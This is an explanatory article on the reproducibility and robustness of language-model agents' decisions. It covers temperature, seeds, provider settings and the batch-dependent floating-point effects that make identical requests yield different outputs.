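# Reproducibility and robustness of decisions made by language-model agents

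## Reproducibility and robustness defined

A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop, ending with an action or answer. Its decisions are reproducible if repeating the same task under identical conditions produces the same decision. They are robust if they stay the same after a change that should not matter, such as a rewording of the instructions, a different sampling setting or a newer version of the model. People easily confuse the two because a failure of either looks the same from outside. In both cases, for example, an agent might dismiss an alert on Monday and escalate the same alert on Tuesday. Working out which property failed requires some knowledge of what goes into a decision.

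### From tokens to a decision

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker.

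The two basic ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the text continues with "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44% of the time. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Jurafsky and Martin explain that sampling is the usual method because greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Each token joins the context for the next one, so a single different draw can change the probabilities of every later token.

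Language models act by writing requests in an agreed format. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer gives the model a list of operations and the inputs each one takes. The model then writes a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. The developer's program, not the model, runs the operation and returns the output as further text. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, usually because it has produced a final answer.

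Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran a language-model agent on 50 invented transaction alerts at a fictional bank. The agent could call a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, and it had to finish with one of three labels: dismiss, investigate or escalate. A run is one complete execution on one alert. The trajectory is the full sequence of tool calls, arguments and results, and the decision is the final label, which is the part that matters for the task.

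Small differences in text can change what an agent sees. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives an example from July 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 5 handled the same faulty data record three times. All three runs called the same four tools in the same order, but one run worded its search for past repairs slightly differently and found nothing, while the other two retrieved a summary of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. All three runs still ended in "escalate", but nothing in the mechanism ensures that such differences will leave the decision unchanged.

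### What a decision depends on

An agent's decision depends first on the model version, meaning the set of numerical weights that training produced. Providers offer models under dated names that always refer to one fixed version (snapshots) and under general names that the provider can point to a new version (aliases). The decision also depends on the prompt, which for an agent includes the standing instructions and the tool descriptions as well as the alert. Sampling settings control how the software draws tokens. The hardware and software on which the provider runs the model can slightly alter the computed probabilities. Tool results enter the context as text, so a sanctions list that changed overnight can change the decision even if nobody has changed the agent. Finally, chance affects which token is drawn at each step.

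The program around the model also belongs on the list, since it can produce a "decision" of its own. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian reports that when the program could not find an allowed label in the model's text, it recorded the last label on the task's list, which was "investigate" for transaction alerts. The logs do not distinguish these defaults from labels the model produced, so a model that garbled its answer in every run would have scored perfect agreement. In the same experiments, requests to Claude models omitted the temperature setting, although the logs recorded it as zero. Such mistakes are probably common. To hold conditions fixed, an experimenter needs a record of what the software sent and received, as well as the intended configuration.

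An experimenter who reruns an agent has to choose whether its tools return live or frozen data. In a live rerun, the agent queries the real systems again, so any difference between runs may come from the agent or from the data. In a controlled replay, the experimenter freezes the data. Khatchadourian points out that storing the answers from the first run is not enough for this, because the agent may send a new query in the second. If the tools modify data, the experimenter also has to reset it between runs.

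Someone who uses a model through a provider's API can fix the prompt, the settings the provider exposes, the model snapshot (if the provider offers one) and, with some effort, the tools and the surrounding program. They mostly cannot control the provider's hardware and software, so keeping the recorded settings fixed does not establish that the provider's computation was identical, as Khatchadourian cautions in *DFAH-Bench*.

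### Two properties, neither implying the other

Reproducibility is agreement between runs when the model version, prompt, settings and environment (the data, the tools and the program around the model) stay fixed. If an agent returns decision d with probability p(d) under those conditions, two independent runs agree with probability Σ p(d)². Reproducibility reflects the effect of everything the experimenter could not fix, mainly chance and the provider's hardware and software.

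Robustness is agreement between decisions when somebody deliberately changes one thing that should not matter, such as wording. If an agent makes decision d with probability p_A(d) under wording A and p_B(d) under wording B, two runs, one under each wording, will agree with probability Σ p_A(d) × p_B(d).

An agent can be reproducible without being robust. For example, a triage agent might escalate a particular alert every time under wording A and dismiss it every time under wording B. Repeated runs with only one wording would agree perfectly, even though the choice of wording determines the outcome.

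An agent might escalate the alert in 70% of runs and dismiss it in the other 30%, with the same frequencies under every wording and model version. The frequencies are then completely robust, but two runs with the same wording would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

Two runs with different wordings also agree 58% of the time if the wording doesn't change the agent's 70/30 split. An evaluator who runs the agent once under each wording will then see the decision flip on about 42% of alerts like this one, and may well blame the wording, even though the flips would be just as frequent if the wording stayed the same. To separate the two causes, the evaluator has to compare agreement across wordings with agreement between runs that use the same wording.

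| Triage agent | Escalates under wording A | Escalates under wording B | Two runs agree, same wording | Two runs agree, different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording settles the decision | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 70/30 under every wording | 70% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Frequencies shift with wording | 70% | 30% | 58% | 42% |
| Always escalates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Applying the definition of robustness requires judgment about which changes "should not matter". If the amount in a transaction rises from $500 to $50,000, a different decision may be right. A paraphrase is meant to leave the task unchanged, but it can change the task by accident. For example, "escalate anything unusual" sets a lower bar than "escalate anything clearly suspicious". Changes of model version are even harder to judge, because customers presumably want a new version to correct some of the old one's errors.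 Khatchadourian recommends specifying before the experiment which decisions should stay the same and which may appropriately change. Otherwise, an evaluator can explain away any instability afterward as an improvement.

### Agreement and correctness

An agent that always escalates is reproducible and robust, but if the alert is a harmless rent payment, the agent is also wrong every time. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) shows an archery target with three arrows close together in the outer ring. The archer is precise but inaccurate, and an observer who does not know where the bull's-eye is cannot detect the inaccuracy from the arrows.

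Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* shows that an automated judge can give consistent verdicts that are often wrong. It tested two judges that approve, block or send for review the actions a banking agent proposes. Each judge saw 108 constructed situations with known correct verdicts, three times each. Jev 1.13 (September 2026 version), which picks from a fixed set of verdicts, gave its most common verdict in 98.7% of repeats on average, but only 54.5% of its verdicts matched the rules. In 46 situations it gave the same wrong verdict all three times. A judge built on the language model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash was less consistent, at 93.1%, but 82.6% of its verdicts were correct. Choosing between them on agreement alone would therefore favor the less accurate judge. Some of the mismatches were between "block" and "review", which both stop the action, but the Jev judge also approved 36 of 108 proposals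 that lacked required evidence and blocked 40 of 107 that the rules permitted.

Agreement across runs is still some evidence of correctness. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, ten times each on 19 office tasks. Where the sequence of tools was highly similar across runs, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was less similar. A likely reason is that easy tasks produce both agreement and correct answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and a Claude model, supports this explanation, since it found that the link between consistency and correctness weakens after accounting for difficulty. On hard questions the link reverses. Of 61 combinations of a hard question and a model in which the agent behaved consistently,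 the scoring marked 52 (85%) incorrect. A high error rate is expected here, because the study defined "hard" questions as those the models on average got right less than 40% of the time, but the result still shows that ordinary agents can behave consistently while being consistently wrong.

### Three standards for a successful repetition

Whether a second run "agrees" with the first depends on what the evaluator compares. The strictest standard is identical text, character by character, which agents rarely produce. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, with temperature zero and a fixed seed (the number that fixes the pseudo-random draws). On one task, about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of questions, but did not produce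 identical text in all ten runs on any question. GPT-4o is now an old model, but other models also vary their wording more than their answers. Yagubyan, sampling at temperature 1, found that final messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time even when the tool sequences were identical.

A second standard requires only an identical decision. For the triage agent, this means the same label, whatever the explanation. This standard fits how a bank uses the output, but it ignores differences in the agent's trajectory. In the July 2026 runs that Khatchadourian reports in *DFAH-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave their most common decision in 95.1% and 94.2% of repeats respectively, but their most common trajectory, counting tool names, arguments and results, accounted for only 51.5% and 45.0%. Some of the gap arises because there are only three possible labels and an enormous number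 of possible trajectories, and some reflects harmless variation in free-text arguments. The gap may still matter to an auditor who must reconstruct why an alert was closed.

The third standard requires repetitions to produce the same distribution of decisions, but individual runs need not match. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose a version of it for researchers who use language models to label texts. They regard a single run as one draw from a distribution. A repetition succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original mean performance. The 70/30 agent easily meets this standard, even though 42% of its pairs of runs fail the identical-decision standard.

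For a triage agent, the distribution of interest is the one for each alert, and estimating it takes many runs per alert. The overall rate can stay the same while individual decisions change. If an agent escalates 70 of 100 alerts on Monday and a different 70 of the same 100 on Tuesday, its overall rate has repeated, but many customers have received a different decision. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera guard against this by also comparing how many individual items change their label. Meeting the identical-text standard guarantees an identical decision, as long as the same program extracts the label. A single pair of runs is not enough to test the distribution standard, because one run under each condition gives almost no information about how often each decision occurs. The appropriate standard depends on the use, and researchers disagree about which one evaluators should demand.

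### A clash of terms

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for these properties, and some terms have opposite meanings in different fields. The National Academies cite a 2018 review by Barba that sorted scientific fields into three groups by how they use "reproducibility" and "replicability". The first group uses the terms interchangeably. In the second, reproducing a result means regenerating it from the original data and code, and replicating it means collecting new data. The third group reverses these definitions. The Academies chose the second usage, in which reproducibility involves the same data, code and conditions of analysis.

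The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computer science's largest professional society, once used "replicated" for results that another team obtained with the original authors' materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped "replicated" and "reproduced" to match other disciplines, so the same word can have opposite meanings on badges from early and late 2020. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses a third term, "repeatability", for researchers repeating their own computations. In metrology, the study of measurement, repeatability is how closely measurements agree when the same operator repeats them with the same equipment over a short time. This is perhaps the closest older concept to rerunning an agent on an identical alert.

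Work on language models also uses these terms inconsistently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" for what the Academies call reproducibility, and "reproducibility" only for applying the same model to new data. They acknowledge in a footnote that some authorities swap the terms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton group (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), avoids both words and uses "consistency", which it measures with a score based only on whether runs succeed or fail, so two different wrong decisions count as consistent. "Robustness" varies least in meaning, though the Princeton group extends it to tool failures and changed data formats.

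| Source | Same task and conditions, run again | An irrelevant item changed | New data or an independent study |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | reproducibility | no separate term | replicability |
| ACM, since 2020 | reproducibility (by another team) | no separate term | replicability |
| Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | replicability | robustness | reproducibility |
| Rabanser and colleagues | consistency | robustness | no separate term |

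*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "consistency" in another sense, to describe an agent that follows a coherent strategy across different tasks. It reports that an agent can repeat its behavior on each task without having such a strategy. "Reliability" is a broader term. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take it from engineering, where it means that a system performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. They also require that the evidence come from the exact configuration in use, so a change of prompt, model or tool means retesting the parts it affects.

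## What temperature zero and a fixed seed guarantee

People who want an agent to repeat its decisions usually start by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed. Both settings control how the software chooses each token after the model has scored the candidates, but they don't affect the scores.

### From scores to a token

A model's direct output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, which engineers call a logit. The sampler, the software that picks the token, converts the scores into probabilities. If y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, Atil and colleagues give the formula as

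p_i = e^(y_i / T) / Σ_j e^(y_j / T)

The sampler divides each score by the temperature, raises e to the result so that every value is positive, and divides each value by the total so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the words "So long and thanks for" could continue with "all", "the", "your" or "that". At a temperature of 1, scores of 2.00, 1.71, 0.92 and 0.30 would give the probabilities in that example (0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08). Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gaps between the scores and raises the probability of "all" to 0.59. At 0.1 that probability is 0.95, and at 0.01 the chance of any other word is about one in four trillion.

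The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. If two tokens tie, the software also needs a rule for choosing between them.

The sampler may adjust the scores before it does any of this. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes two penalties that discourage repetition. The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, and the frequency penalty subtracts a further amount for each appearance. If both were set to 0.2 and "all" had appeared once, its score would fall from 2.00 to 1.60, and greedy decoding would pick "the", at 1.71. Two experimenters who both report temperature zero may therefore have used different rules for picking tokens.

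Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the fewest tokens, starting from the most probable, whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, a top-p of 0.7 would keep "all" and "the", and the sampler would rescale their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. A top-k of 1 keeps only the most probable token, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. One user in the OpenAI developer forum discussion *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* recommends a top-p of one millionth for the same purpose.

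Finally, the sampler generates a number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose range contains it. Without truncation, "all" covers 0 to 0.44, "the" covers 0.44 to 0.77, and so on, so a draw of 0.43 selects "all". The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. Restarting the generator with the same seed produces the same sequence of draws.

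A seed fixes the random draw of 0.43 but not the boundaries it is compared with. If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.42 and "the" 0.35 in a second run, the same draw now selects "the".

### The exact guarantee

Two runs of greedy decoding produce identical tokens if they start from the same text, have identical scores at every step, and use the same score adjustments and tie-breaking rule. Two sampling runs do too if the seed, random number generator and other settings also match. Under these conditions, both runs choose the same first token, so they start the second step from the same text, and so on to the end. For an agent, the tools must also return identical results.

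Temperature zero and a fixed seed don't guarantee that the scores will be identical from run to run. The provider's hardware computes the scores through a very long calculation, and small differences in rounding can change them even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

A seed adds nothing to true greedy decoding, which makes no random draws. Temperature zero and a fixed seed are therefore alternatives, and they respond differently when the scores shift slightly. Greedy decoding changes its choice only if the two leading tokens are so close that the shift reverses their order. In the example above, "all" would still have been chosen, at 0.42 against 0.35. Seeded sampling changes its choice whenever the draw falls in the narrow range that a boundary between tokens has moved across, which can happen at any token. If, for illustration, the shifts altered one draw in 10,000, a 5,000-token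 answer would have a 39% chance of containing at least one changed token (1 − 0.9999^5000).

Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee that the agent will make the decision it would make most often under sampling. A triage agent's explanation, for example, might open in one of three ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "dismiss", while the other two have 0.3 each and always lead to "escalate". The agent would escalate the alert in 60% of runs at temperature 1 but dismiss it every time at temperature zero, because greedy decoding picks the most probable next token regardless of what follows.

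| Setting | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | The rule: take the highest score | The scores, and which token wins a tie |
| Top-k of 1 | One candidate remains, so the draw has no effect | The same as for temperature zero |
| Seed | The sequence of pseudo-random draws | The scores that set the boundaries |
| Identical prompt and tool descriptions | The text the agent starts from | Tool results, and everything the model writes |
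| Model snapshot | The model's weights | The hardware and software that run it, and how long it stays available |
| Matching backend fingerprint | Nothing (it is a record, not a control) | Differences in scores within one backend configuration |

### What the providers promise

None of the three large US providers promises identical output. In a guide still current in June 2026, OpenAI offers only "(mostly) deterministic" results from Chat Completions, one of its developer interfaces, when the seed and all other parameters stay the same. When OpenAI introduced the feature in November 2023, it described the seed as a "best effort" and said there was still a "small" chance of a different response when the seed, the parameters and the reported backend configuration all matched.

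Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says it is "not uncommon" to see some variability even with the same seed and backend. In its demonstration, Microsoft asked for a story about the origin of the universe three times with the seed set to 42. Two of the stories share a sentence in which "a tiny point of light appeared" and then diverge in the next one. The results were still much more alike than without a seed, so setting one probably does reduce variation in practice.

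Developers may not be able to rely on the seed for much longer. Users in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in Chat Completions and that the newer Responses interface lacks it.

The most accessible description of the seed for Google's models comes from LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. In that description, too, the seed is a best effort with no guarantee of deterministic output, and changing the temperature or the model can alter the response even if the seed stays the same. Each request gets a random seed by default, so an experimenter who leaves the field empty has not fixed the seed.

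Anthropic never promised determinism at temperature zero. In September 2025 its developer reference still offered a temperature setting from 0.0 to 1.0, with a warning that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". The company has since withdrawn the setting from its newer models. A user of the code editor Cursor posted the resulting error message, "temperature is deprecated for this model", in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Claude Sonnet 5 also no longer supported temperature, top-p or top-k.

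The change has since reached the tools developers use to send requests. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that version 1.0 of its Python library, released on August 20, 2026, removed all three settings from the standard request. The notes for October 7 list a possible error when any of them is sent to Claude Haiku 5.5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted them in November. In late November, Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the Python library, listed neither temperature nor seed.

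OpenAI's newer models have restrictions too. In a bug report for the website software Drupal, the user siva01 quotes an error in which an OpenAI model rejects top-p, and lists the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 families as affected. The rejection seems to depend on whether the model is set to reason before it answers. Users can therefore no longer run many current models at temperature zero.

Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) explains that developers cannot turn off Fable 5.1's reasoning, and that the model determines when and how much it reasons. Developers can set an effort level, but this fixes neither the length nor the content of the reasoning. They can no longer force the model to call a particular tool, which used to be a way to fix one step of a trajectory, but they can still require a tool's arguments to match a declared format. For a triage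 agent, such a format could limit the final label to dismiss, investigate or escalate. This would prevent garbled labels but would not fix which of the three the agent chooses.

### Settings that never reach the model

A developer may set the temperature to zero and get a different temperature without any warning. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores the three sampling settings, including temperature, for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error. An experimenter could therefore run the same code on several models, record temperature zero for all of them, and never learn that one had used its default.

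A programming error can do the same. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug that Agno fixed in its agent framework in May 2026. The framework checked whether the developer had set a temperature by testing whether the value counted as true. Python counts zero as false, so the framework treated an explicit zero as unset, and Claude ran at its default temperature of about 1. Other values went through correctly, so the bug affected only users who had asked for the least randomness.

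Both cases resemble the mismatch that Khatchadourian found between logged and transmitted settings. Logging the outgoing request would have exposed the Agno bug, but it doesn't show what a gateway discards afterward, so the experimenter also has to check which parameters the gateway forwards. The experimenter can also send an invalid temperature, such as −5. If the request succeeds, something along the way has probably discarded the value.

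### Fingerprints and snapshots

OpenAI's responses can include a system fingerprint, a short code that identifies the backend configuration that produced the response. OpenAI advises that if the fingerprint changes, outputs may differ because its systems have changed. When it introduced the feature, OpenAI expected such updates a few times a year. It also said that the fingerprint changes when the developer changes the request's parameters, so a new fingerprint points to a backend change only if the parameters stayed the same.

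Suppose an evaluator runs a triage agent 20 times on Monday and 20 times on Thursday, and the number of escalations falls from 19 to 12. If the fingerprint also changed, the backend is a plausible cause, but the evaluator cannot confirm this by rerunning the agent on Monday's backend because a request has no field for choosing a fingerprint. If the fingerprint stayed the same, a known backend update is less likely, but ordinary variation within that configuration is still possible. An agent run involves many requests, so the evaluator should record the fingerprint for each one and treat runs with different fingerprints as separate groups.

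Anthropic's reference lists no equivalent. The "prompt fingerprint" in Anthropic's documentation shows whether two requests begin with the same text, which matters for reusing stored computation, but it gives no information about the backend. The response does name the model, which is worth logging because a developer can switch on an optional feature that passes a declined request to a different model. With that feature on, some runs in an experiment may come from a model the experimenter didn't intend to test.

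A developer can request a snapshot by name, so it fixes more than a fingerprint does, but only while the provider offers it. Anthropic's *Release Notes* show that Claude Opus 4.1 came out on August 5, 2025. Anthropic says it retired the snapshot one year later. Requests to it now return an error, although researchers can apply for continued access. Anthropic plans to retire its Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, dated September 29, 2025, on November 30, 2026. Ordinary customers therefore have about a year from either model's release to repeat results published on it.

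Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that commercial models can change in ways their version names don't reveal. They ask researchers to report the configuration as well as the version, and to include an open model for comparison. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model's weights, so it can still be run after its provider retires it.

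They also cite an attempt to reproduce 18 software engineering papers from 2024 that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Most of these failures were due to missing materials, so the attempt is poor evidence about sampling, but it does show that reporting the temperature helps little when the rest of the setup is missing.

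### A test under supposedly deterministic settings

A 2024 experiment by Atil and colleagues remains the best-known measurement of what these settings achieve on hosted models. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The researchers randomly chose eight multiple-choice tasks from two standard benchmarks, on subjects from European history to professional accounting. They ran each model ten times on each task, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. They set temperature to zero and top-p to 1 (which excludes no tokens), and fixed the seed.

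On some tasks, the best of the ten runs scored up to 15 percentage points higher than the worst. The paper also gives a much larger gap of about 70 points, but this is between two scores calculated from all ten runs combined, not the scores of individual runs. The first score counts a question as right if any run answered it correctly, and the second counts it as wrong if any run answered it incorrectly. For Mixtral on college mathematics these scores were 75% and 3%, so Mixtral was right in at least one run and wrong in at least one other on 72% of the questions.

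The results varied enormously by task and model. These are the figures for prompts with worked examples:

| Model (2024 test) | Navigation: same answer in all ten runs | College math: same answer in all ten runs | College math: identical text in all ten runs | College math: median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 50.0% | 0% | 69.0% |
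| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.4% | 25.0% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84.8% | 7.0% | 0% | 31.5% |

On the navigation task, which asks whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, four of the five models almost always repeated their answers. In college mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo was by far the most repeatable but got most questions wrong, while GPT-4o was the most accurate but repeated its answer on only half the questions. Response length may explain part of these differences. Across the experiment, longer responses tended to have lower agreement, as one would expect if each additional token is another chance to diverge. But harder questions may also produce longer responses, and a correlation cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

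Some of the disagreement may come from the program that extracted the answers, which relied on many hand-written rules. The test also used single questions rather than agents, and an agent that makes ten requests in a row has more opportunities to diverge.

Nobody can repeat the test in this form on a model that doesn't accept a temperature setting. Khatchadourian's July 2026 runs of Claude Sonnet 5 used the model's default settings, so they can't show whether temperature zero works any better on hosted models now than it did in 2024.

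Atil and colleagues also ran the smaller Llama model on their own graphics processors, without the techniques that commercial services use to handle many requests quickly, and got the same output every time. When other companies hosted the model, all ten runs gave the same answer on as few as 22% of the questions in a task. The researchers couldn't inspect the hosted systems and could only speculate about the cause, but the contrast suggests that the variation came from how those services computed the scores rather than from the sampler or the model.

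## Why identical requests still get different answers, and how to prevent it

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, or 1008, which rounds to 1010. A language model's scores come from billions of additions, and on most servers the order of those additions depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

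In bfloat16, the 16-bit number format commonly used for language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078 in bfloat16. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each sum rounds to 1. In the 32-bit format, which keeps 24 binary digits instead of 8, both orders give the same result here, although they can differ for other numbers.

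### From server load to a different word

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when it does many calculations in parallel. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size changes constantly. The GPU does its arithmetic with small programs called kernels, many of which divide their work according to the batch's size.

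*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two processors. If the batch contains only this row, giving it all to one processor would leave the other idle, so the kernel gives each processor half the row and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, the kernel can keep both processors busy with whole rows, and it computes ((a + b) + c) + d. With the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and each sum rounded to three significant digits, the row adds up to 1010 on its own and 1000 in the batch of four. Only the number of other rows affects the result, not their contents.

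Reusing stored results can also change the order of additions. Servers often keep intermediate results for text they have recently processed, and Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that the additions group differently depending on how much of a request the server processes at once. This probably matters for agents in particular, since an agent typically resends a growing context with every request, and the server may or may not still have the earlier part stored.

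The resulting differences in the scores usually change which word greedy decoding chooses only when the top candidates are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, so greedy decoding chose "know". In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly answers to the same request diverge. They ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then at a load of six requests per second, generating 512 tokens each time. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, and some answers matched throughout. But after the first mismatch, most pairs of answers matched for almost no further tokens before diverging again.

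The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature zero. The 1,000 completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

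The most common completion appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen runs would have produced identical text less than 8% of the time. But both versions of the birthplace are correct, so an evaluator who compared only the facts would have counted them as agreeing.

### How often the answer changes

In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported how often a change in load affects the final answer. They tested two open models on 1,319 school math problems, using greedy decoding and three levels of load: eight requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With the standard settings of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed between load levels on 790 problems (60%), but its answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. Overall accuracy barely changed (93.7% to 94.0% for the Qwen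 model) because the changes mostly canceled out.

For agents, the more relevant test is whether the model calls the same tool with the same arguments. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) ran 188 requests from a standard tool-calling benchmark and found that changing the batch's shape altered the call in two of them, about 1%. If each call in a ten-call trajectory independently had that chance of changing, about 10% of trajectories would contain at least one altered call. This is a rough estimate, since later steps depend on earlier ones and many altered calls would lead to the same decision.

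Yuan and colleagues found much larger effects in models that write long chains of reasoning. They ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition math problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16.

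| Model (2025 test) | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models. The 9.15-point figure is partly due to the small size of AIME'24, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, but its text varied far more. In bfloat16, the text differed between at least two of the 12 configurations on 99.6% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 5.8% in 32-bit.

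Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the hardware and the batch size, so they were testing robustness. But if the provider of a hosted model moves a request to a different type of GPU, any change in the answer looks to the user like a failure of reproducibility.

### Thread scheduling or batch size

Sources disagree on whether thread timing or batch size changes the order of addition. GPUs run thousands of threads (small streams of instructions) at once, and according to the first explanation, the order depends on which threads finish first. If 100 processors each add a number to a shared total as soon as they are ready (an operation called an atomic add), the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, could differ every time, even if the server handled exactly the same requests. Yuan and colleagues write that "thread scheduling" determines the order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes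 their paper as an example of this explanation and argues that batch size is the real cause.

The evidence mostly favors batch size as the cause. He and colleagues multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, although the GPU was running many threads in parallel. They then multiplied a single row by a matrix, first on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed. They explain that the kernels a language model uses to generate text normally contain no atomic adds, because programmers have found equally fast methods that add numbers in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues agree.

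The Feynman experiment is the most direct evidence for the batch-size explanation. When He and colleagues replaced the kernels with versions whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. If thread timing had been the main cause, this replacement should not have removed the variation. The explanation also fits the earlier finding by Atil and colleagues that a small Llama model gave the same output every time on their own hardware, without the batching techniques of commercial services.

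Yuan and colleagues measured differences between configurations rather than between repeated runs on the same one, so their data don't favor either account. A different number of GPUs or a different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added even if thread timing has no effect. Their advice about number formats doesn't depend on which account is right.

Batch size doesn't explain every case. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 with an identical prompt, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. With the default kernel for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, four runs produced two or three different texts. At step 280, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to reverse the order of the two leading tokens. That difference of 0.125 is a single rounding step for bfloat16 numbers of this size. Turning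 off the kernel made the runs identical. Qi and colleagues don't identify the mechanism inside the kernel, though thread timing may well play a part. Anyone who needs exact repetition should therefore test for it at a fixed batch size before testing the effect of load.

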